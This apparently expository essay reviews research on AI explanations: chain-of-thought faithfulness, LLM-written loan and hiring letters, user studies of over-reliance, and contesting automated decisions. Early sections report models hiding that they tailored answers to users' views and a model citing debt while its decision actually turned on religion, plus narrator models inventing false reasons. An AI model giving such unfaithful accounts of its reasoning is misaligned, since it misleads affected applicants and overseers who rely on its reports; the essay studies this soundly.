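Recent models still don't reliably disclose less obvious influences on their answers. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each model also received evidence of the user's own views, either in the user's message or through a tool that fetched something like the user's emails. When an answer followed those views, they checked whether the model stated in its reasoning that it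 had decided to tailor the answer. Every model did this less often when the evidence came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The models also disclosed tailoring less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw emails or notes than when they received a summary. Instructing them to name the source of everything they used did not reliably help.

Anthropic describes the written reasoning of its Claude Opus 4.8 as "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". This is a developer's assessment of its own product, and it concerns whether the model does what its reasoning would lead people to expect. The reasoning could predict the model's behavior well and still omit something that influenced the model.

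### A loan decision with the reason left out

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (*Biases in the Blind Spot*, 2026) looked for influences that occur naturally in loan, hiring and university applications. They had a language model suggest facts that might affect the decisions, then created pairs of applications that differed in one of those facts. They counted a fact as an unstated bias if changing it shifted decisions in a consistent direction and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs that received different decisions.

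Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It never cited religion in its reasoning. In the refusal, it reasoned that the applicant's debt was too high for his income, while in the approval it reasoned that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Across 2,500 applications, mentioning a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, but religion was cited in the reasoning for only 12.4% of the pairs in which the decision changed.

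An applicant who read the refusal would see an ordinary objection to his debt and have no reason to suspect anything else. The bias appears only when someone compares the two applications. Most of the biases were this small. The seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current models. The method would work on any model that a regulator can run.

### Do self-explanations contain any real information?

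The hint test looks for failures, so it can't show how much a typical explanation is worth. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also argue that it becomes less informative as models stop falling for hints, although the hints in Young's study still changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model. They propose asking whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will decide in similar cases:

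**gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)**

Suppose an observer correctly predicts 70% of a lender's decisions on similar applications, and 79% after reading the model's reasons. The explanation removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the gain is 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks such as predicting heart disease or income from a short description of a person. The similar cases were real records that differed in one or two features. Every model's explanations helped, by 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decision-making that an outsider lacks, which counts against dismissing self-explanations as invention.

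But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Among the larger recent models, around 7% of explanations were this misleading.

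The observers in this study were language models, so the gains show that the text contains the information, but not that a loan applicant could extract it. Even the best explanations eliminated just over a third of the observers' errors.

### Putting SHAP values into plain words

A chatbot has an easier job when it is given an explanation and only has to rewrite it. Anyone who has the original can also check the rewrite against it. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested such rewrites on 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admission. Five language models received the three largest SHAP contributions for each person and wrote a letter. The researchers then checked whether each letter was right about which features had counted for the person and which against.

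| Language model | Directions correct |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% |

At least 28% of GPT-4o mini's letters must have contained a reversal, since a letter can't do worse than get every direction wrong. In 86% of all the reversals, the letter presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision, which Van den Bulck and colleagues call a plausible falsehood. For instance, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 letters, with the explanation that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. Women had this level of experience more often than men, so they received more false explanations. The letters got the direction of the most important feature right for 37% of women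 and 70% of men.

Sometimes all three features in the list counted in the person's favour, so none of them supported the decision. Two of the models then generated made-up problems, such as "faced challenges in the past" for students who had never failed a class.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 made few such errors, but its letters were still unequal. When it was given the race of law school applicants, 38% of its letters to non-white applicants included a disclaimer that race had played no part in the decision, compared with 12% of its letters to white applicants. Letters were limited to 250 words, and those with a disclaimer mentioned fewer of the applicant's other features. Withholding race removed this difference, but withholding such facts from the smaller models did not stop their reversals.

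A lender may still prefer a small language model because it is cheap to run. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) chose one for that reason. They followed the usual advice and gave it only computed values and told it to avoid jargon. They examined the explanation it wrote for an applicant who wanted to borrow $92,000, as much as he earned in a year. The size of the loan was by far the largest reason for his 94% predicted risk of default, but the explanation left it out. It listed his age, his income and his plan to start a business as causes of the high risk, though all three had lowered it. This is one case with a small, old model, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

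### Why good writing doesn't help

Neither credit study tested whether readers noticed the errors. An applicant with only the letter would have trouble spotting them, since nothing in the sentence "Your short work experience counted against you" shows that the SHAP value was positive. Common sense won't help her much either, because the narrators mostly erred by replacing a surprising fact with what people would expect, so the false version is often easier to believe than the true one.

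Fluent writing makes an explanation more plausible, whether or not the facts are right, because it connects them and gives them a purpose. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for explaining clinical predictions, compares raw SHAP values with narratives based on them. On criteria meant to reflect what people want from an explanation, the narratives scored 0.807 and the SHAP values 0.558. The narratives were easier to make sense of, but they contained slightly less information about the model because they covered features carrying only 94% of the total SHAP weight.

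### Tying the text to the computation

Software can check a narration before anyone receives it. Pratama and Tseng propose three checks: the text must mention only features on the list the narrator received, the direction it gives for each feature must match the list, and it must include the most important feature. If the text fails, the lender sends a standard letter with the correct values filled in.

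Suppose a chatbot receives the applicant's SHAP contributions (+0.083 for income, −0.042 for debt and −0.417 for late payments) and writes, "We refused you because of your high debt. Your income also counted against you." The lender's software would block this letter because it gives the wrong direction for income and leaves out the late payments, although both features it mentions are on the list and the direction for debt is right.

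*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) adds a step in which the software sends the errors back to the narrator with the correct values, and the narrator revises its text. A language model must first extract the claims from the text, which can introduce new errors. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked their own extraction by hand and found it fully correct for 94 of 100 letters.

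These checks don't cover what the text adds to the facts, such as an invented reason why late payments matter. They also test the text only against the SHAP values, which may themselves mislead. For example, "Your debt slightly lowered your result" would pass, although paying off the debt would never have changed this applicant's decision.

Agreement between two models is a much weaker safeguard. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) pairs a random forest that predicts diabetes with a language model that looks up medical texts. The language model makes its own prediction and explains it, and the clinician sees that explanation only if the two predictions match. They matched for 82% of patients. But the explanation gives the language model's reasons, and the random forest may have reached the same prediction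 for different reasons.

A rule-based model can tie an explanation most closely to a decision, because it can record the rules it applied. In one version of the medical programs that Xu and colleagues generate, each patient follows a single path of conditions to a prediction. Software could copy those conditions into fixed sentences, much as MYCIN printed its rules in the 1970s. The explanation would be stiffer than a chatbot's letter and might include conditions that made no difference, but it couldn't reverse a feature's direction or invent a feature.

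No such record exists when the language model itself makes the decision. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) therefore treats a model's stated reasons as unverified claims and compares them with SHAP values computed from the model's outputs. A lender could also test a stated reason by removing the fact it cites from the application and rerunning the model, several times if its answers vary.

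## Do explanations help lay people understand and judge AI decisions?

Even a faithful explanation is useless to a reader who can't do anything with it. Experiments that test whether explanations help people measure different things. Some show people an explanation and ask them to predict the model's output. In the loan example, they might predict its decision on an applicant with no steady income, low debt and a clean record. Others ask people whether they feel they understand. Still others test whether people make better decisions with the model's help, as a loan officer would by following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. People often do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

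### Predicting what the model will do

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two common forms of explanation. The 340 participants, recruited online, completed 27,600 trials, about 80 each. A small neural network used six features to classify wines as high or low quality and mushrooms as edible or poisonous. The researchers fitted simple surrogate models to imitate it. One group of participants saw rules, drawn as a decision tree with two or three levels of questions. Another saw weights, which are numbers to multiply by the feature values before adding up the results. A third group saw a random mixture of the two.

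Participants first predicted the network's output for a series of cases, sometimes with the explanation on the screen and sometimes from memory. After each answer they saw the network's actual output. They then had to change one feature of each case to flip the network's output. The table gives the comparisons in which rules and weights clearly differed.

| Test | Correct with rules | Correct with weights |
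|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms: predict the output with the explanation in view | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Wine: predict the output from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Wine: change the output | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Rules worked well for the mushroom dataset, probably because its decision tree was slightly smaller and the effects of its features were less linear. But people found rules hard to remember. When they couldn't see the tree, their accuracy on the prediction tests fell to 63.9% on both datasets, where guessing would give 50%. People who had learned weights did about as well from memory as when they could see them.

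The advantage of weights on wine is therefore narrower than it looks. With the tree on the screen, the rules group predicted 74.8% of wines correctly. A loan officer who sees dozens of cases a day might need to remember an explanation, but an applicant who can reread her refusal letter doesn't.

Participants found it harder to change an outcome than to predict one, which is a problem for refused applicants, who want to change theirs. The participants' reasoning was only part of the cause. The surrogate tree's cut-offs often differed from the network's, so a participant could follow the tree correctly, moving a feature just past its threshold, and still get the same output from the network.

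Bin Rawshan and colleagues also excluded 300 people, nearly half of those they recruited, who failed simple comprehension questions after a tutorial. The percentages in the table therefore describe only people who could read the explanations, but a lender can't exclude customers who are unable to read them.

Earlier comparisons of rules and weights gave conflicting results. According to Bin Rawshan and colleagues, one found that rules called anchors helped people predict a model more precisely and with less effort, but a broader one favoured the weights produced by LIME. When people had to judge altered cases, one experiment found neither format clearly better, and another found that weights helped with editing text. A large comparison found single decisions easier to follow in a decision tree than in a weighted formula. The wine and mushroom results may explain this conflict, because the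 better format depended on the data, the task and whether people could still see the explanation.

### Reading too much into an explanation

People can understand everything an explanation contains and still draw conclusions that it doesn't support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this with 200 people, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each participant saw explanations of models that predicted the risk of diseases such as diabetes. The models were interpretable and the explanations were faithful to them, so any misunderstanding came from the reader.

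The study used four kinds of explanation: a ranking of features by importance, a coloured map of how two features affect the output, a counterfactual, and a description of the whole model. For each one, participants judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge the first statement but not the second. For example, a chart showed how important each biomarker was to a model, and one statement was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The right answer was "impossible to infer", because the chart showed how much each biomarker mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

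| Explanation | Correct about what it contained |
|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% |
| Feature importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| Description of the model | 50% |

People did much worse on the statements that the explanations left open. Counterfactuals had the best result, at 39%, and the other three kinds scored significantly lower. The map and the importance ranking were the easiest to understand, but they also misled people the most.

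When an explanation gave enough information to judge whether a statement was true, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who got it wrong. But when it didn't, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. Psychologists call this sort of mistake the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something in far more depth than they do.

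The refused loan applicant could easily make a similar mistake. She might conclude from "We refuse everyone who has late payments" that the lender approves everyone else, or from "We would have approved you if you had no late payments" that her debt will never matter. Neither conclusion follows, and both are false for the loan model. Xuan and colleagues recommend stating an explanation's limits or adding a second explanation that covers what the first leaves out. The lender could add, "If you lose your steady income, your debt could also lead to a refusal."

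### Does more control improve understanding?

Interactive explanations seem like a remedy, since people could use them to test their own assumptions. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tested this idea with 64 non-experts in a laboratory in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*. Participants studied a model's decisions through counterfactuals and could ask for new ones as often as they liked. The settings that produced the counterfactuals stayed the same for one group, while the computer varied them at random for another. The third group chose which features the counterfactuals could change and how much weight each feature had.

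The three groups scored about the same on a test of what they had learned and were equally satisfied. The group with fixed settings felt they understood the most. The group with the most control reported the most mental effort and frustration.

Some earlier experiments found that interactive explanations worked better than static ones. In one about student applications, sliders improved measured and perceived understanding, though people took longer. But Kölmel and colleagues point out that people using an interactive version often receive more information than those using a static one. When they gave every group equivalent information, they found no benefit from interactivity. Their study was small, so it could have missed a modest effect.

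It also shows why a satisfaction survey is a poor test of an explanation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues note that people's ratings of their own understanding often don't correlate with objective tests of it. If customers call a bank's refusal letters clear, the bank still doesn't know whether those customers could say what would change the decision.

In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) let some participants edit the model. The 43 participants were university students who predicted a model's outputs for incomes, house prices and heart disease. They first received guideline rules for each task, but the researchers had trained the model on data that followed a different pattern from the rules. One group could only read the model's decision tree. A second could edit the tree by hand, which changed the model. A third could edit it with automatic suggestions for better cut-offs or a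 better structure.

| Task | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| House price | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |

The table shows how often participants predicted the model correctly with the tree in view. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to active learning, because people remember what they produce better than what they read. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it."

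That remark also shows the problem with the comparison. The editors were predicting what a model would do after they had changed it to match their own ideas, while the readers had to work out somebody else's model. Editing also lowered accuracy on data like those used to train the original model, from 78.9% to 59.8% when done by hand and to 69.9% when done with suggestions. It raised accuracy on data that matched the guidelines. Editing might suit a team of doctors who know something that isn't in the data. A loan applicant can't rewrite her lender's model, so we can learn little about her from the result.

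### When a clear model makes people miss its errors

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested the assumption that people who understand a model can more easily notice when it is wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model.

Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone given a model saw the same predicted price. The model used either two features or all eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. The first two experiments also included a group with no model. Because the predictions were identical, any difference between the groups with a model had to come from how the researchers presented it.

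In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the clear two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box. Following them more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants were.

The researchers then tested apartments for which the model's price was far too high. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who were given a model did worse than people who weren't, and those who could see its formula did worst. The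 second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, gave much the same results.

People missed the number that caused the error, even though the formula displayed it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the details on the screen had distracted participants from the apartment's odd layout. Two findings support this. The people who saw all eight features with their weights did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating the prices of ordinary apartments. In the fourth experiment, the difference between the clear and hidden models almost disappeared when a note marked an apartment as unusual.

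The third experiment used a measure called weight of advice, which captures how far people move towards the model:

**weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|**

The weight a person gives the model is how far they move from their first guess toward its prediction, as a share of the gap between the two. It runs from 0 for someone who ignores the model to 1 for someone who adopts its estimate. If someone first guesses $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.3 million, the weight is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The weights were about the same for the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. People became slightly more confident in the clear model in the first experiment, but not in the second.

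These results show that publishing a model's formula isn't enough to make people notice its mistakes. They don't show that interpretable models are worse than black boxes, since the harm appeared on one or two strange apartments and a simple warning nearly removed it.

### Over-reliance and average accuracy

The people who accepted the inflated price were over-relying on the model. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. An explanation that only makes people more willing to accept the AI's output reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, and average accuracy may not reveal that increase.

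Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 decisions by an AI that is right about 80 of them:

| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) | Officer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | Follows it in 70 | Overrules it in 10 | 80 |
| With explanations | Follows it in 78 | Overrules it in 4 | 82 |

The explanations raise the officer's accuracy from 80% to 82%. But the officer now accepts 16 of the AI's 20 mistakes instead of 10, which is much worse for the people whose applications the AI got wrong.

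In experiments, adding explanations to AI advice improves people's average accuracy only slightly. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 33 studies from 27 articles, all of which asked people to choose between possible answers. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). That would put a typical participant ahead of about 70% of the unaided group. They did better than people who received the same kind of advice without explanations by only 0.09 standard deviations, which would put a typical participant ahead of about 54% of that group.

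Most of the benefit therefore came from the advice. Even the figure of 0.09 may be too high, because the less rigorous studies found larger effects:

| Risk of bias in the study | Added benefit of explanations |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (not statistically significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall benefit fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

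Explanations can help with some tasks even if their average effect is near zero. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which an AI helped people judge texts. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when the task was to spot deceptive writing, but explanations barely helped when it was to decide whether a text was positive or negative. Most readers can already tell whether a review is negative without having the angry words highlighted. They are much worse at spotting lies, so a hint about what the AI has detected helps them more.

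A loan officer would probably gain little from learning that late payments counted against an applicant, since they would expect that. It would be more useful to learn that the model treats a payment one day late like a payment ninety days late.

### Trust and acceptance

Many experiments measure whether explanations increase trust or acceptance. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 experiments on how people respond to explanations. Explanations often increased trust, but in some experiments they had no effect or reduced it. In most of the experiments that measured acceptance, people took the AI's advice more often when it came with an explanation. Far fewer experiments tested whether people could detect wrong advice.

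Higher trust is a good result only if it is justified. Some of the reviewed experiments found that explanations had no effect on trust, or reduced it, when the AI was not very accurate. This may mean that the explanations worked for customers, though a company that wanted them to accept its system might call it a failure.

People's ratings of explanations also don't always match their behavior. In one study covered by the review, Silva and colleagues found that their 286 participants rated counterfactuals as significantly more explainable than no explanation, but the explanations had no clear effect on how often people complied with the AI.

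The evidence on over-reliance is mixed. Reinhard and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied too heavily on an AI when they had no explanation, while the apartment experiments might suggest the opposite. The results may differ because people were given different information. An explanation that reveals an implausible reason gives people grounds to object, while a long formula full of reasonable-looking numbers may not.

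### Do heatmaps help people?

*How explainable AI affects human performance* reviews 68 user studies of image heatmaps. The maps improved people's performance in some studies, but quite often they had no effect or made it worse. Benefits were less common in tasks about the image itself than in tasks about the AI.

For example, a radiologist mainly needs to judge the image, such as whether it shows pneumonia, while an engineer often needs to check whether the model relies on something it shouldn't. A map that shows a model using the hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray could help the engineer a great deal but the radiologist very little.

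Chapagai and colleagues' X-ray tests suggest one reason radiologists might not benefit from heatmaps, since those for false alarms were about as concentrated on the chest as those for correct findings. Better training in reading heatmaps wouldn't solve this if they don't contain the information needed to tell the two apart.

Patients would find it harder to benefit from a heatmap of their own scan, because they would have to know what healthy tissue looks like in that part of the body as well as what the colours mean.

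### Measures against over-reliance

Researchers have tried several ways to make people think before they accept an AI's answer.

**Deciding first.** In the third apartment experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. Those who could see the model's formula then corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments had. They may have noticed the strange layouts while working alone. Having people estimate first is a form of cognitive forcing, in which the interface makes people reason for themselves instead of just accepting an answer. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance. It also takes longer, which an employer that bought an AI to speed up its decisions may not want.

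**Flagging unusual cases.** The warning in the fourth apartment experiment nearly removed the harm from transparency. But the researchers knew which apartments were unusual because they had chosen them. A lender would need a reliable way to find unusual applicants, and its model will also make some mistakes about applicants who look ordinary.

In some of the experiments that Reinhard and colleagues reviewed, a score showing the model's confidence helped people decide when to trust the model. The score doesn't explain the model's reasons, but in the X-ray tests it was better than the heatmap at separating correct findings from false alarms.

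**Using counterfactuals.** Reinhard and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and Chew in which counterfactuals reduced over-reliance among experts and lay people. A counterfactual can show that a model would reverse its diagnosis because of a trivial change, which gives the reader grounds to doubt it. Haag found that counterfactuals had no effect on average accuracy, but the two results are compatible because people who become more sceptical may also reject more good advice.

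*Explanations are a Means to an End* proposes testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that add information they don't already have. For example, a bank could find out which mistakes its loan officers usually miss and design explanations that help them catch those mistakes.

The apartment experiments offer the best evidence for a specific remedy, because they had many participants and changed little between conditions. But they tested the remedy on very few unusual cases. The same note may not work for a judge reading a risk score, who may have no way to tell an unusual defendant from a typical one.

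### Who took part in these experiments?

The apartment experiments recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for money. Participants in the first two earned a flat $2.50 however accurate they were. Bin Rawshan and colleagues' participants received £7 for a session that took 51 minutes on average. Chen and colleagues recruited students from one university. Reinhard and colleagues report that most of the experiments they reviewed took place online and few used a working AI system. Many used mock-ups so that the researchers could control how accurate the AI seemed.

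These designs randomly assign people to different versions of an explanation and keep everything else the same, so researchers can be fairly sure that the explanation caused any difference in the results. It is much harder to know how large the difference would be in a bank or a hospital. A crowd worker loses nothing by overpricing an apartment, and people with more at stake might pay closer attention and notice more errors. They might also be rushed, or afraid of being blamed for overruling the system.

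The tasks also represent professionals better than people affected by a decision, because in most of the experiments on decisions, participants played the professional who receives advice and can reject it. A refused applicant can't overrule the decision, but she knows things about her own case that a crowd worker couldn't, such as whether she paid late. An explanation that barely helped a participant estimate a stranger's income might let her spot a false record.

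None of the experiments described here tested people on a decision that an AI had made about their own lives. Lenders could run such a test fairly easily, since they already send out many refusal letters. A lender could randomly vary the wording, then ask recipients which facts led to the refusal, whether those facts were correct, and what the model would decide if one of them changed.

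## Can an explanation help someone overturn a wrong decision?

An applicant who seeks recourse after being refused a loan accepts the decision and tries to get a better one next time. If she contests the refusal instead, she argues that the lender made a mistake and should reverse it. The GDPR gives people a right to contest some automated decisions but doesn't specify what evidence they need.

### What counts as a wrong decision?

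In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) judge decisions by the decision maker's own aims. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so a refusal is *normatively correct* if the applicant would not have repaid. Nobody can know this in advance, so the lender estimates the applicant's chance of repaying and sets a minimum chance it will accept. A refusal is *epistemically correct* if the true chance for people with the applicant's features is below that minimum.

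Suppose a lender approves only applicants whose chance of repaying is above 80%, and 60% of people with a steady income, high debt and late payments would repay. Refusing everyone in this group is epistemically correct, but normatively wrong for the 60% who would have repaid. A refusal is epistemically wrong if the lender makes it only because its model's estimate of the chance is wrong or its data about the applicant are false.

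Freiesleben and colleagues arrange possible challenges in four levels, from strongest to weakest:

| What the applicant can show | What it means | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is wrong about her | She would repay | Facts the model left out |
| The decision is wrong given the model's features | People with her true features repay often enough | False data, or equally good models that disagree |
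| A decision is wrong somewhere nearby | The lender misjudges her or someone similar | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with common sense |
| An estimate is wrong somewhere nearby | The model's numbers are off, but perhaps no decision is | A LIME explanation that conflicts with common sense |

### Why common sense isn't enough

Legal scholars have suggested that people could contest decisions by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues test this idea on German credit records. A large decision tree refused someone who wanted to borrow 1,344, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight, implying that asking for more money made an applicant safer.

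This shows that the tree is wrong about either the smaller loan or the larger one. The mistake could be the approval, so the inconsistency alone doesn't justify reversing the refusal.

They prove the point with an invented lender. Each applicant has a score between 0 and 1 that equals her true chance of repaying, and the lender wants to approve people from 0.5 upwards. Its faulty model doubles any score below 0.5, and turns any higher score into 2 minus twice the score. It therefore approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. Each type of explanation can reveal a real fault in this model without showing that the decision in question is wrong:

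- **Counterfactual:** The model refuses someone with a score of 0.20 but would approve her at 0.26. Two such similar people should get the same decision, but the right decision for both is a refusal.
- **LIME:** For someone with a score of 0.60, LIME correctly reports that a higher score would lower the model's estimate. That is absurd, and the estimate of 0.80 is indeed wrong, but she should still get the loan.
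- **Anchor:** The model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75, although a score below 0.5 is a good reason to refuse. This exposes a wrong approval at 0.49, but the approval of someone at 0.55 is right.

Common sense was correct in all three cases, which is the most favourable assumption, but it is often wrong. A lender may properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. People with very high incomes can also have irregular earnings, so more income does not always mean less risk.

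A conflict with common sense is still a reason to look more closely. But most models make some mistakes, so a lender could admit to one and reasonably ask whether it affected this applicant.

### Three kinds of evidence that could reverse a refusal

#### Equally good models that disagree

A lender could usually have built many other models that predict about as well as the one it uses. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when such models disagree about the same person. Suppose the lender trains 100 equally good models on its past loans, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. Only one answer is correct given her features, so either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong, and a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

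Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell applicants this figure. They consider it grounds for challenging the decision unless the lender has a good reason to prefer its own model. The lender must also choose the comparison models without looking at the applicant's data, since it could otherwise pick ones that agree.

However, the 30% describes how the lender chooses a model, not the chance that this refusal is wrong. If refusal is correct, all 70 models that refused her are right, including the lender's. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) likewise explains that disagreement between models shows that a prediction could have been different, whether or not it is correct. Such disagreement gives the applicant a good argument for careful human review, but a weaker one for automatic approval.

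*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) calls the minority share the conflict ratio. It is 0.30 in this example and can't exceed 0.5. To estimate it, a developer retrains the model many times with different settings and resampled data, keeps the versions that are accurate enough, and counts how many make each decision about the person.

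A lender that wanted to report little conflict could skip the resampling. In one test, half of the invented cases had outcomes no more predictable than a coin toss, so the true conflict ratio was 0.5. Training 10,000 decision trees on the same data revealed far too little disagreement, while 200 trees trained on resampled data came close to the true ratio. The definition of "accurate enough" is also open to dispute. Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted any model within ten percentage points of the best one, which was right about 78% of the time. A lender could fairly object that a model with 68% accuracy is not as good as its own.

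Similarly accurate models may disagree about individuals less often in practice than in theory. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built point-score models from about 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia, where staff have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Similarly accurate models agreed much more often than they would in the theoretical worst case. When models disagree, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of them assigns. A lender could similarly approve anyone whom at least one model approves, but it would probably lend to more people who default.

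#### False data about the person

Suppose the applicant proves that the late payments on her file belong to someone else. She actually has a steady income, high debt and no late payments, and the lender's model approves applicants with that combination. To defend the refusal, the lender would have to question the model it relies on for everyone else.

Correcting a mistake doesn't always change the decision. If the lender had wrongly recorded her debt as high, but the late payments were hers, the corrected file would still lead to a refusal. She therefore needs to see the data the lender used and find out what the model would decide with the correct data. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend "what-if access", which lets people submit a limited number of altered files to the model.

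#### Facts the model left out

Perhaps the late payments are the applicant's, but they all date from a month when her bank's payment system failed. The model has no feature for such failures. Refusal can be justified by the evidence about people with late payments in general and still be wrong in her case once the lender knows why she paid late.

Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence, and it comes closest to showing that a decision is wrong about the person herself. It rests on the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. The principle has mathematical support. If a lender knows exactly how likely each applicant is to repay, and approves everyone who is more likely than not to do so, extra facts can't increase its average number of mistakes.

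In practice the lender has no model that includes bank failures, so it can't calculate her new chance of repaying. She has to persuade someone that the failure explains the late payments, and that person has to judge her argument without a formula. Some wrong decisions can't be shown to be wrong when they are made. If every known fact points to default but the applicant later wins the lottery and repays, the refusal was normatively wrong.

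### Evidence for a review and evidence for a reversal

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard. They distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and ask only whether counterfactuals can provide the first kind. By that standard, an explanation that shows a nearby error might still be useful.

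They also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues mostly set aside. "You would have got an interview if you had been white" may be enough on its own to justify a challenge. Other counterfactuals need more support. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. To contest the rejections, he would need to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would also have to show that his illness affected the result but had little to do with how well he could do the job.

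A company that sends only the counterfactual with the smallest change may never mention race, even if race affected the decision, because another year of experience might also have got the applicant accepted. A counterfactual about race could help the applicant contest the decision, but it wouldn't show them how to succeed next time, since they can't change their race. A single counterfactual will therefore rarely do both.

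Checking for discrimination can also take many counterfactuals. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Two yes/no characteristics give three other combinations to check, and ten give 1,023.

Counterfactuals work less well for other mistakes. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan, Yaojun, whom a model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. He learns that the rating would change if he ate meat. This pattern makes sense for most people, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to give him too much iron. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern doesn't fit him. In another example, a bank rejects Aisha's mortgage application because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual might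 happen to mention the ratio, but showing her the file would be easier and more reliable.

They propose letting people test several counterfactuals of their own choice on the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The case worker could have told Behm to ask about the personality test. This help would cost money, and the number of questions would have to be limited because enough answers can reveal the model or other people's data. In the loan example, eight questions would reveal everything.

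### A right to test the model

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) turns a similar idea into a legal proposal. A person could request access within 30 days of an adverse decision and submit up to 50 altered copies of her file to the version of the model that made it. The company would not have to disclose how the model works.

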